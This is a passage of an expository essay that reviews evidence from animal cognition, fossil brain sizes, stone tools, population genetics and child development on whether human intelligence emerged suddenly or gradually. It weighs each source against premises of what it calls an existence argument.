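Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one about as varied as the sample. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for a display of identical icons and log₂ n bits for one with n different icons, so 16 different icons give 4 bits and two give only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find it harder to tell two different icons from two identical ones than to tell 16 different icons from 16 identical ones. In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned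 the task with 16 icons, and then the experimenters cut the sample to two. The people were hardly affected. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched but fell to chance when they differed.

A chimpanzee named Sarah is the only animal reported to have completed true analogies. She judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated the result. When other researchers retested Sarah on analogies between shapes, they found that she was counting how many features had changed, treating a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill.

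According to Penn and colleagues, language alone doesn't explain the difference between human and animal minds. Some people with almost no grammar can still reason about causes and about other people's thoughts. Some patients with dementia also lose the ability to combine relations even though their language is largely intact.

The critics mostly accept that there is a gap but dispute its cause. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they first had the experiences that prepare children for it. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the difference comes from external symbol systems, which people have to learn. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent break to the extinction of every species between us and chimpanzees, which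 leaves only the two ends of the series to compare.

This last point matters most for the existence argument, because a gap between living species doesn't show how fast it opened. Penn and colleagues themselves say that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. A difference in kind could have come from one lucky change, as some theorists believe happened with language, or from many small ones. A difference in kind also gives little support to E4, the premise that a small change in some underlying quantity produced a large change in results, because if apes lack a way of representing the world, more of what they already have might never produce it.

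### More capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that human minds differ from ape minds only in degree, because humans have greater information capacity. This capacity is how much information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time. They propose that genetic changes raised it in humans, probably by adding neurons, and that our other mental advantages resulted from this increase. Any test of analogy, tool use or grammar also requires memory, so an animal may fail because its memory is too limited. Failure therefore can't show that the animal lacks a special faculty for analogy or grammar.

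One of the theory's three predictions is that other species should partly succeed at everything supposed to be uniquely human, and they often do. Crows can match relations of shape, colour or size, chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, and macaques can learn to group symbols into a hierarchy with extra training. But this is weak evidence for the theory. Penn and colleagues would say that the crows may be using a shortcut, and we would also expect partial success if humans differ by several separate adaptations.

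The theory also predicts that humans should do better than other animals on simple tests of learning and memory. In one test, the subject finds food by tipping over the odd one out of three wooden objects. To reach 90% accuracy, children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average and six-year-olds needed 96. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Humans are unlikely to have evolved a special adaptation for this task. Words may have helped the children, though, since a six-year-old can think of the odd object as "the different one".

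The remaining prediction is that a small gain in capacity can produce a new ability. Imagine a learner that has to hold a sequence in memory in order to find the rule behind it:

| Items it can hold | What it has | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AB | Two different items |
| 3 | ABA | The first item has returned; ABAA, ABAB or ABAC could follow |
| 4 | ABAB | The pair AB, repeated |

A learner that can use four items of the sequence ABAB can see that a pair repeats and then recognise the same pattern in CDCD, but with only two or three items it finds no rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a more general version of this example on a computer. They counted a sequence as having a pattern if some program for producing it was shorter than the sequence. Very short sequences generally had no such program, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Patterns began to appear once the learner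 could use more than four or five items.

Many human abilities seem to need four items. An analogy compares two pairs of items, and the simplest nesting of one phrase inside another also has four parts. Several abilities could therefore become possible at about the same time, as E4 requires.

But the exact threshold depends on how the learner works. A learner that held only three items at a time could also discover the rule behind ABABAB if it counted how often the first item matched the third. It also isn't clear that apes and monkeys hold fewer than four items. Baboons can recall sequences of four locations at better than chance, compared with six for humans, and after a year of practice chimpanzees roughly matched people at recalling the positions of five briefly flashed numerals. A learner may need extra capacity to work on the items as well as hold them, but in that case nobody knows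 where the threshold is, and Cantlon and Piantadosi concede that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

They also cite a theorem about computers. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only the patterns that a computer with a fixed memory can, so it can't handle nesting of unlimited depth. With slightly faster growth, it can recognise more. This proves that memory thresholds exist in computation, but not that one lies between apes and humans, since every brain has a finite memory.

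If the capacity account is right, a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, so we don't have to choose between the two. This account supports E4 more directly than the others do. But some rules need more memory than others. Unless most of the important ones need about the same amount, a steady rise in capacity would add abilities one after another, and overall progress might look fairly smooth.

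### Learning from other people

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans' main advantage is in learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The children should have been ahead by about the same amount on every kind of task if humans simply had more general intelligence, but only on the social tasks if humans had evolved special skills for taking part in a culture.

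| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The pattern fits the cultural hypothesis well, but the tie on the physical tasks depends on a single trial, in which the participant had to rake in a reward with a stick. In that trial, 74% of the chimpanzees, who were ten years old on average, succeeded, compared with 23% of the toddlers. Without it, the averages would be about 73% for the toddlers and 67% for the chimpanzees. The gap on the social tasks also depends heavily on learning by watching, which had only three trials. Without those trials, the gap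 falls from 38 points to 20.

Guessing also makes the comparison harder, because a correct guess was possible on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. On a task with two choices, an animal that knows the answer 20% of the time will score 60%, and one that knows it 60% of the time will score 80%, so guessing cuts a real difference of 40 points to 20. The children's advantage was probably uneven across the two kinds of task, but less so than the headline figures suggest.

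Herrmann and colleagues offer another interpretation of their results. The children also did better on the causality tasks that didn't involve using a tool, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. Perhaps humans are special because they understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Penn and colleagues hold a similar view.

Defenders of the capacity account can say that children of two and a half are too young for a difference in capacity to show. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the view that an ape can do anything a child can until the age of about three. They also argue that learning by watching is especially demanding because the demonstrator sets the pace. This could explain the large gap in learning by watching, but it doesn't so easily explain why the children were twice as good at following a person's gaze, which seems to require little memory.

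The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives accumulated culture more weight than individual skill. European explorers stranded in harsh environments often starved where local people had lived well for centuries. The explorers were no less intelligent than the locals but lacked their inherited knowledge of which plants to eat and how to prepare them. If most human success is like this, E3 is partly wrong, because greater intelligence explains only some of that success.

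Culture can have a threshold effect of its own. Suppose that each generation of a group invents one new skill and successfully passes on a fraction f of the skills it inherits. The number of skills settles where losses balance inventions, at

1 ÷ (1 − f).

If children learn half of what their parents' generation knew, the group ends up with two skills. At 90% it has ten, and at 99% it has a hundred, even though nobody has become more inventive. But a group that starts with ten skills and copies at 99% would need 59 generations, or about 1,500 years, to reach fifty.

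Culture can't be the whole explanation, because an ape that grows up among people doesn't develop a human mind. In one study, researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar exposure to language from an early age. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The study included only one child and one bonobo, but other apes with years of language training also plateaued at an average of fewer than two words. The learners must already differ in some way, perhaps in mental capacity. In an experiment with a puzzle box, some chimpanzees and capuchins learned solutions of one or two steps by watching, but only the children learned the three-step solution. A modest gain in memory could therefore make copying more reliable, and most of the resulting change would then appear over many generations in what groups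 knew.

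## How fast human intelligence evolved

If much of what sets humans apart is knowledge that groups built up over time, then brains and know-how could have changed at different speeds. Fossil skulls record brain size, while stone tools give some idea of what their makers had learned. Both bear on E2, the premise that the last stretch from apelike ancestors to humans was short by evolutionary standards and changed the brain only modestly.

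### Seven million years of skulls

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line. Researchers estimate the size of an extinct hominin's brain from the space inside its skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees.

| Hominin | Approximate date | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
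|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | Before 12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
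| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 | Over 500 |

Most of the growth in brain size came in the last two million years, about one part in 2,000 of the history of life. So E2 is right that the change took a short time by evolutionary standards. The word "modestly" is harder to defend, because the brain has tripled in size since *Australopithecus afarensis*, although a bigger brain may still be organized in much the same way.

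Brains grew too slowly for the animals themselves to notice. Average brain volume doubled between *Homo habilis* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, over roughly 1.2 million years. At 25 years per generation, that is 48,000 generations, each adding about 0.013 ml on average, or a quarter of a drop of water.

The average rate of brain growth would be the same whether brains grew steadily or in a few sudden spurts. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to test whether brains grew mainly when new species appeared. Later members of a species tended to have bigger brains than earlier members, whereas brain size should have stayed about the same within each species if growth had come mainly with new species. The number of times a lineage had branched didn't help to predict brain size. Growth was also faster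 in more recent species, which fits the idea that bigger brains and richer culture each favoured the other.

Tattersall and colleagues instead think most increases in brain size came with new species. East African skulls from about 2 million to 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth, and then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears about 600,000 years ago with a much larger brain. Part of the disagreement is about which species the skulls belong to. Skulls from Java get bigger over time, but if the latest and largest belong to a separate species, the increase is a difference between two species rather than growth within one.

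Püschel and colleagues have the stronger case, because they repeated their analysis with several rival classifications and got essentially the same result. Their weak point is body weight, which they needed to judge whether a brain was large for the body. They had no weight estimate for 184 of the 285 skulls, so for each of these they drew one at random from the weights of similar fossils. Even if Tattersall and colleagues are right, the African leap falls in a gap of about 300,000 years, enough time for about 12,000 generations.

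Brain size is also an unreliable guide to ability. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain of only about 512 ml, and the average human brain has shrunk by about 11% since the late Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues conjecture that brains shrank because people had begun to think in symbols, which took less brain tissue. An important change in the brain's wiring could have happened quickly and left no trace in any skull.

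### Three million years of tools

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps in each toolmaking method to measure how complicated toolmaking became. To estimate what toolmakers can manage without inherited knowledge, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones worked by inexperienced people, and stones flaked at random.

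Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that making a tool took one to six steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, no more than in the comparison cases. It took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. The longest sequence therefore grew by one step over the middle 1.2 million years and by 11 over the last 600,000. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

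Much of the brain's growth had already happened by then. The handaxe, a stone shaped on both sides, had hardly changed for over a million years, which *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) describes as a period of stasis. So bigger brains didn't quickly lead to more complicated stone tools.

Stone tools alone make early human technology look more static than it was. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) reports bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, controlled fire by 780,000 years ago, and wooden spears and structures by 400,000 years ago. Key describes the changes from one toolmaking tradition to the next as gradual and overlapping.

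Toolmakers also built on older skills. In *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior*, Stout and colleagues compared modern reconstructions of toolmaking from about 2.5 million and 500,000 years ago. The later methods used the same basic actions in more complex sequences.

The earlier skills were useful on their own. A hominin who could strike a sharp flake but couldn't shape a handaxe could still cut meat from a carcass. Human intelligence therefore developed in stages, even if some of the later ones were fast.

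### The "human revolution"

Many archaeologists once thought the decisive change came much later. *Expanding the causal menu* describes the once-standard view that fully modern behaviour appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago.

Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, placed the origin in Africa and proposed a biological cause. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, begins with a delay. People with modern or nearly modern skeletons lived in Africa between 150,000 and 50,000 years ago, but what they left behind looked much like the remains of Neanderthal life. Then, between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, a whole set of new behaviours appeared:

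- indisputable art and ornaments
- standardised tools of bone, ivory and shell
- fishing
- elaborate graves
- the transport of good stone over scores or hundreds of kilometres
- settlement in the coldest parts of Eurasia

Klein argues that the simplest explanation for so many changes happening together is a change in the brain. Some earlier advances in behaviour coincided with brain growth, so this one probably had a neural cause too. But brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so the change must have been in their organisation. Klein admits that this is a problem because skulls preserve very little evidence of how a brain was organised.

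The evidence for a link between brain growth and earlier advances has weakened since 1995. At that time, the oldest known tools were about 2.4 million years old, close in age to the first members of the genus *Homo*. The oldest tools now known, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old. Tattersall and colleagues find no sign that brains grew when australopiths, the smaller-brained hominins before *Homo*, began making tools.

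McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, rejected the idea of a sudden revolution. They proposed that modern behaviour built up gradually in Africa, starting about 200,000 to 150,000 years ago according to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*. If so, the change would look sudden in Europe because people arrived there with skills developed elsewhere. Klein also places the origin in Africa, so the dispute depends on how many of the new behaviours were already present there before 50,000 years ago.

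African finds since the late 1990s have mostly favoured the earlier dates. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* lists ochre pigments and pierced seashells, often with traces of pigment on the shells, from about 100,000 years ago. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, archaeologists found several plaques about 80,000 years old, engraved with geometric patterns, and evidence that people hardened materials in several stages. Discover's *radical revision to timeline of human behavior evolution* reports on three papers that put key parts of modern behaviour much earlier, before 300,000 years ago.

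Defenders of a late revolution set a high standard for such finds. According to a passage quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, the evidence should be fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from sealed, deeply layered deposits. This standard is reasonable because a single stone could have been scratched by accident or slipped down from a younger layer. But neither explanation easily accounts for perforated shells from several sites or repeated engravings from one cave.

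According to *The acheulean handaxe*, many markers of modern behaviour appear at scattered African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappear between 75,000 and 60,000, and return later at different times. A lasting improvement in the brain can't easily explain this pattern, because people who stopped making beads, for example, would still have had the improvement. But a group can lose a skill if too few children learn it.

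Some researchers still argue for a leap but put it earlier. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, date the first signs of symbolic thought to about 100,000 years ago and attribute them to the appearance of language. An older essay, *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human*, discounts earlier evidence such as grinding pigment, gathering shellfish and trading materials over long distances, because these are practical activities that may show complex thinking without symbols.

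This version allows for a sudden change in behaviour without a sudden change in biology. Tattersall and colleagues think that the brain needed for language evolved with our species more than 200,000 years ago, and that people invented language only much later. They compare this to the ancestors of birds, which had feathers long before they could fly. If they are right, people had brains capable of language for perhaps 100,000 years before they invented it.

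### The search for a gene

A late change in the brain's wiring ought to have left evidence in our genes. One candidate was FOXP2, a gene related to language. People in whom it malfunctions have trouble speaking, and Stanford Magazine's *RED ALL OVER* (2002) reported that research on the gene supported Klein's theory. But Bolhuis and colleagues note that geneticists later found the modern version in Neanderthals too, so it can't explain a difference between them and us. FOXP2 is also only one of many genes that speech and language require.

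Geneticists can now list the few genetic changes that all or nearly all living people share but that Neanderthals and other archaic humans lacked. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, think it unlikely that any one of these changes directly produced a single mental operation. They know of no new behaviour in any species that arose from one mutation. Genes that affect the brain work in networks, and changing one affects many others.

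This is evidence against a single "intelligence gene", but it doesn't show when the changes that mattered happened. Key points out that researchers lack ancient DNA from the Stone Age, which makes it hard to see how genes and culture affected each other. Even a well-dated genetic change might be a result of new behaviour. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread in several populations alongside animal herding.

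### Can Merge come in halves?

The most precise theory of a sudden genetic origin comes from linguistics. In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that one mutation gave a single individual the core of human language. They call this core Merge, an operation that combines two units into a larger one. Merge turns "the" and "book" into {the, book}, and it can then combine the result with "bought":

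{bought, {the, book}}

Because Merge can work on its own results, it can build sentences of any length. It also explains how a word can have two roles in a sentence. In "Guess what boys eat", "what" introduces the question and is also the thing eaten. Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Berwick and Chomsky, derive this double role by applying Merge to a phrase and a part of that phrase.

Berwick and Chomsky think that Merge came from a single mutation, partly because there was too little time for several. They also argue that there can be no partial version of Merge. A creature can form infinitely many sentences if it can apply an operation to its own results and only a finite number if it can't, with no intermediate stage. As they put it in a passage that Martins and Boeckx quote, "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield."

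Martins and Boeckx reply that this confuses what the brain does with how it does it. An operation that takes one line to define may need many brain circuits, each of which may depend on many genes. Fossils show that upright walking did not come from a single mutation, since several species of *Australopithecus* walked on two legs while keeping features suited to climbing. Yet the same reasoning would imply that it did, on the grounds that half of the ability would be useless.

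They also argue that Merge is less simple than it looks. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", "dog" goes with "chased" and "cat" goes with "escaped", so one pair of linked words sits inside the other. In Swiss German the links can cross. "We helped Hans paint the house" is ordered "we Hans the house helped paint", where "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint". Crossed links take more memory than nested ones, so the ability to handle them could have evolved thousands of years later.

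Martins and Boeckx argue that nobody can infer the number of mutations from a formal definition. They don't claim that language evolved in these two steps, and each step could itself have been abrupt. The argument from infinity also overlooks an intermediate stage. People lose track after a few levels of nesting, so an ancestor who could manage only one or two levels would already have benefited. Berwick and Chomsky could answer that such an ancestor had all of Merge but lacked the memory to use it fully. In that case, though, much of the improvement in what people could say would have come from memory, which can grow gradually.

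### Why many medium steps beat one large one

The argument about time is easier to test. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues accept Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and calculate what follows. They assume a breeding population of at most about 15,000 and a window of about 100,000 years, or 3,300 to 4,000 generations.

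They describe a mutation by its fitness advantage, s. A person with an advantage of 0.1 leaves on average 10% more children than others do, and a person with an advantage of 1 leaves twice as many. For a mutation to become universal, two things have to happen, so the model multiplies their probabilities:

chance that the mutation occurs × chance that it spreads

Most new mutations disappear, even helpful ones, because the first person to carry one may die young or have children who don't inherit it. For a single new mutant in a population of this size, the chance of spreading to everyone is about

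1 − exp(−2s ÷ (2 + s)).

A mutation is more likely to spread if it gives a large advantage. Berwick and Chomsky also assume that Merge improved private thought, which helps their case. If Merge had helped only with communication, the first person to have it would have had no one to use it with, and the mutation would have been far less likely to spread.

Such a mutation is unlikely to arise, because a species that has been evolving for a long time is already fairly well adapted and most available improvements are small. According to a standard result in evolutionary theory, the sizes of helpful mutations then follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in size cuts the probability by the same factor. De Boer and colleagues set the average advantage at 1/30, so the chance that a helpful mutation has an advantage of at least s is exp(−30s).

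| Advantage | Chance that a helpful mutation is at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation with an advantage of 1 is about five times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 0.1, but hundreds of billions of times less likely to occur.

On these figures, a population would need on average about 22 trillion helpful mutations before one gave an advantage of at least 1 and also spread. It could gain the same total advantage in smaller steps with about 500 helpful mutations. About 3% of helpful mutations spread, and those that do bring an average advantage of about 0.065, so roughly sixteen of them are enough.

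Sixteen lucky events can be more likely than one if each has many chances to happen. When a small helpful mutation dies out, another with a similar effect will probably arise, and several can spread through the population at the same time. When de Boer and colleagues simulated the process, one step was almost never enough, and nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. Their result therefore supports the view that a moderate number of medium-sized changes is more likely than one huge change or thousands of tiny ones.

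The average of 1/30 is the weakest part of the calculation because it comes from a small set of measurements on viruses. Nobody has comparable data for humans. The measurements suggested an average between 1/37 and 1/53, but de Boer and colleagues chose a higher figure to avoid a bias against large mutations. If the true human average were 1/3, about one helpful mutation in twenty would have an advantage of at least 1, and a single step would no longer look absurd. The comparison also doesn't show that 500 helpful mutations would have occurred within 100,000 years.

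The model also doesn't show whether Merge can be divided into smaller steps. If it can't, Merge couldn't have evolved that way, and the better odds of that route don't matter. Defenders of a single mutation could then treat Merge as one of Carter's hard steps, an extremely unlikely change that happened suddenly.

### What gaps in the record can hide

The earliest known example of anything is almost never the first that existed. Key estimates from the spacing of known sites that hominins began to make stone tools about 3.9 million years ago, nearly 600,000 years before the oldest tools found so far. Wood, hide and fibre survive much less often than stone, so the gap is probably larger for them.

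Missing evidence can also make a gradual rise look like a sudden start. Suppose that people wore shell beads in one camp in 20 at 100,000 years ago and in half of all camps at 40,000 years ago. Suppose too that beads survive in only one in ten of the camps that had them, and that archaeologists dig 50 camps from each date. They have a 78% chance of finding no beads from the earlier date, but only an 8% chance of finding none from the later one. The most likely result is a record in which beads seem to appear suddenly, although their use had grown only tenfold in 60,000 years. Klein himself lists larger populations among the changes after 50,000 years ago, and more people would have left more camps to find.

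Gaps in the record can also hide a sudden change. If fossils from several lineages are plotted on one chart, or their dates are uncertain by tens of thousands of years, a real jump will look gradual. The fossil and archaeological records therefore can't rule out an important change that took only a few generations, though they offer no good evidence of one. Even Klein's revolution could, by his dates, have taken 10,000 years, or 400 generations.

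The pace of change clearly increased. Brains took about two million years to grow from the size of *Homo habilis*'s to ours, toolmaking became much more complicated within the last 600,000 years, and art and ornament became common within the last 100,000. But the fastest changes came after brains had stopped growing, and there is the least evidence of a biological cause for them.

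## How intelligence develops in a child

Psychologists can watch intelligence develop in a child from week to week, while archaeologists studying how human intelligence first arose must rely on finds that are often thousands of years apart. Children are also a good test of whether any known mind is fully developed from the start.

### What infants can do

Some abilities need no practice. A newborn goat starts moving at once when set on the ground, but not when set on a small raised platform. Rats raised in darkness avoid an apparent drop the first time they see light. Elizabeth Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, reviews these experiments and argues that human infants also start out with at least six systems of "core knowledge", which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

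Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In one experiment, newborns heard sequences of syllables while they looked at pictures of several objects. When the numbers being compared were 4 and 12, they looked longer if the number of objects matched the number of syllables. They couldn't tell 4 from 8, but by six months babies can distinguish numbers in that ratio.

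Core knowledge leaves out a lot. Ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe come out in turn from opposite sides of a screen. When the experimenters removed the screen to reveal only one object, the babies showed no surprise, although they had noticed that the two looked different. In another experiment, 18-month-olds looked for a hidden object in a rectangular room after turning with their eyes closed until they lost their bearings. Like rats, they searched by the shape of the room and ignored a brightly coloured wall that they could have used to identify the right corner.

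Spelke takes such similarities as evidence that core knowledge is ancient and that humans share it with many animals. If so, core knowledge can't be what sets adult humans apart, and children have to build on it. Spelke (2000) proposes that they learn to count by drawing on two early systems, one for tracking individual objects and one for estimating quantities. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute human uniqueness to greater information capacity, also point out that people have to acquire language, mathematics and logic, even if each relies on some innate mechanisms. A baby's rough sense of number is therefore a weaker but useful version of an adult ability.

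### Stages and overlapping waves

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages, each with its own logical rules, and that children move abruptly from one stage to the next. A standard example is conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes. An experimenter pours the juice from one of two identical glasses into a taller, thinner one. Children of four to six tend to think the taller glass has more, while older children know that the amounts are equal.

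The American psychologist Robert Siegler thought that the stages came partly from the way researchers tested children. If they report only the typical answer at each age, development will look like a staircase. Siegler's microgenetic method tests the same children many times while they are learning, and Science News' *Learning in Waves* describes how the staircase then disappears. A child adding 3 and 5 might count from one on Monday, count up from five on Tuesday, remember the answer on Wednesday and go back to counting on Thursday. The use of each strategy rises and falls like one of several overlapping waves, and better strategies gradually take over. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) confirmed this pattern statistically for multiplication.

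### Do children grasp conservation in a jump?

Children might still learn some things abruptly. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, looked for a jump in conservation with the help of catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in causes can produce abrupt changes in results. In their model, the misleading look of the glasses pulls the child towards the wrong answer and mental capacity pulls towards the right one. The child's performance, X, settles at a value for which

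X³ − aX − b = 0.

Roughly, b is how far capacity outweighs the misleading appearance, and a is how strong the two are together. The table shows how X changes with b, first when the conflict is weak (a = −3) and then when it is strong (a = 3).

| b | Weak conflict | Strong conflict, b rising | Strong conflict, b falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
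| 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Performance improves smoothly when the conflict is weak, but when the conflict is strong, it improves only a little until b passes 2 and then jumps, which is a threshold effect. If b falls again, the child keeps the new understanding until b drops below −2, a delay mathematicians call hysteresis.

Van der Maas and Molenaar gave 101 children, mostly aged six to ten, a computer test of conservation 11 times over seven months. Of these children, 31 used both the wrong rule (the higher level means more) and the right one during the study. In 24 of the 31, the score rose sharply between two sessions about three weeks apart. One child changed rules during a pause of about 30 seconds within a session. Just before they got it right, seven children went through a phase of answering "equal" even when the amounts differed.

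These results are less decisive than they look. Van der Maas and Molenaar concede that fast but continuous growth could also explain the sharp rises. The test also makes sudden jumps in scores more likely. A child who follows the wrong rule gets every misleading question wrong, and one who follows the right rule gets them all right. So the score jumps when the child changes rules, even if the child's confidence in the new rule has been growing for months.

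Hysteresis would be better evidence, because it isn't expected from ordinary continuous growth. To look for it, the experimenters rolled a ball of clay into a longer and longer sausage, then shortened it again, and asked 65 children at each step whether its weight had changed. Forty-three answered correctly throughout, and only 11 response patterns showed either hysteresis or a single jump. Van der Maas and Molenaar call this result inconclusive.

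Other abilities show less sign of a jump. In a common test of whether children understand false beliefs, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. About 20% to 30% of three-year-olds pass such tests, compared with about 80% of five-year-olds. But an average of 80% could mean that four children in five always pass, or that every child passes four times in five. Baker, Leslie and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind*, therefore tested 52 children repeatedly between the ages of three and five. The children changed in many different ways, and the results gave little support for sudden gains in competence. In an earlier study that the paper describes, 9 of 21 children began to pass and later failed again.

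Failing a false belief task also doesn't prove that a child lacks the idea that other people can be wrong. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six on a version that didn't require them to set aside their own knowledge. The younger children passed as often as the older ones. A child who already understands false beliefs can seem to gain that understanding suddenly when one obstacle to passing disappears.

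Infrequent testing can also make a skill seem to appear suddenly. Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, took daily records of 32 motor skills in infants and removed some of the days to imitate less frequent testing. Identifying the shape of development correctly depended on how often the skills were sampled. If tests are three weeks apart, and between them a child spends two weeks showing a skill on some days but not others, the child will seem to have gained the skill all at once.

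### The vocabulary explosion

In their second year, children start to learn words much faster. One explanation is that something changes in the learner, such as a sudden insight that everything has a name. *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion* (McMurray, 2007) showed that no such change is necessary. Learning speeds up if children work on many words at the same time and there are fewer easy words than moderate or difficult ones.

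McMurray compares words to jars, with bigger jars for harder words, as Live Science's *Secret to Toddler Vocabulary Explosion Revealed* reports. Suppose that a child has 1,000 jars and that one drop falls into each of them every week. The child knows a word when its jar is full. If most of the jars are medium-sized, the result might be:

| Weeks | Jars that fill up | Words known |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
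| 11–20 | 20 | 25 |
| 21–30 | 75 | 100 |
| 31–40 | 200 | 300 |
| 41–50 | 400 | 700 |
| 51–60 | 200 | 900 |
| 61–70 | 75 | 975 |
| 71–80 | 25 | 1,000 |

The child learns 100 words in the first 30 weeks and 600 in the next 20, even though the jar for each unlearned word gains one drop a week throughout. If there were equal numbers of jars of every size, the child would learn 125 words every ten weeks, with no explosion. If the child learned words one at a time, from easiest to hardest, learning would slow down because each word would take longer than the last.

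In McMurray's simulation of 10,000 words, the learner acquired 1,481 in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600, a rate more than eleven times as high. Learning still accelerated when each new word made the remaining ones harder to learn, and when McMurray estimated difficulty from how often words occur in real speech. Frequency is only a rough guide to difficulty, since researchers don't know exactly what makes a word easy or hard, according to Science News' *Calculating the Word Spurt*.

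Children may still have a naming insight, but a vocabulary explosion is not evidence of one, because word learning would speed up with or without it. Counting spoken words also misses some of the earlier progress, because young children understand many more words than they can say. *Word Learning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that they may know that "gazelle" names an animal before they know which one.

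McMurray expects the same pattern in any system that learns many things in parallel, and some gains in AI models that look sudden may have a similar cause. This both weakens and supports the existence argument, because a burst of new abilities in human evolution wouldn't have required a sudden change in the brain but would still be real.

### When language is missing

Most children hear language from birth, so it is hard to tell how much of their development depends on it. Deaf children provide some evidence. About 90% to 95% of them have hearing parents, according to *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language*, and many encounter sign language only after the age at which children normally learn a first language.

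The later deaf children start learning a first language, the worse they tend to do in that language and in any later one, according to research summarised in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*. Grammar suffers most clearly. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* reports that it stays rudimentary in deaf people who never securely learned a first language. The ability to process meaning seems to be less affected. In *The influence of language deprivation in early childhood on L2 processing*, Skotara, Salden and colleagues (2012) showed early signers, late signers and hearing Germans written German sentences containing a word that made no sense, and the three groups had similar brain responses.

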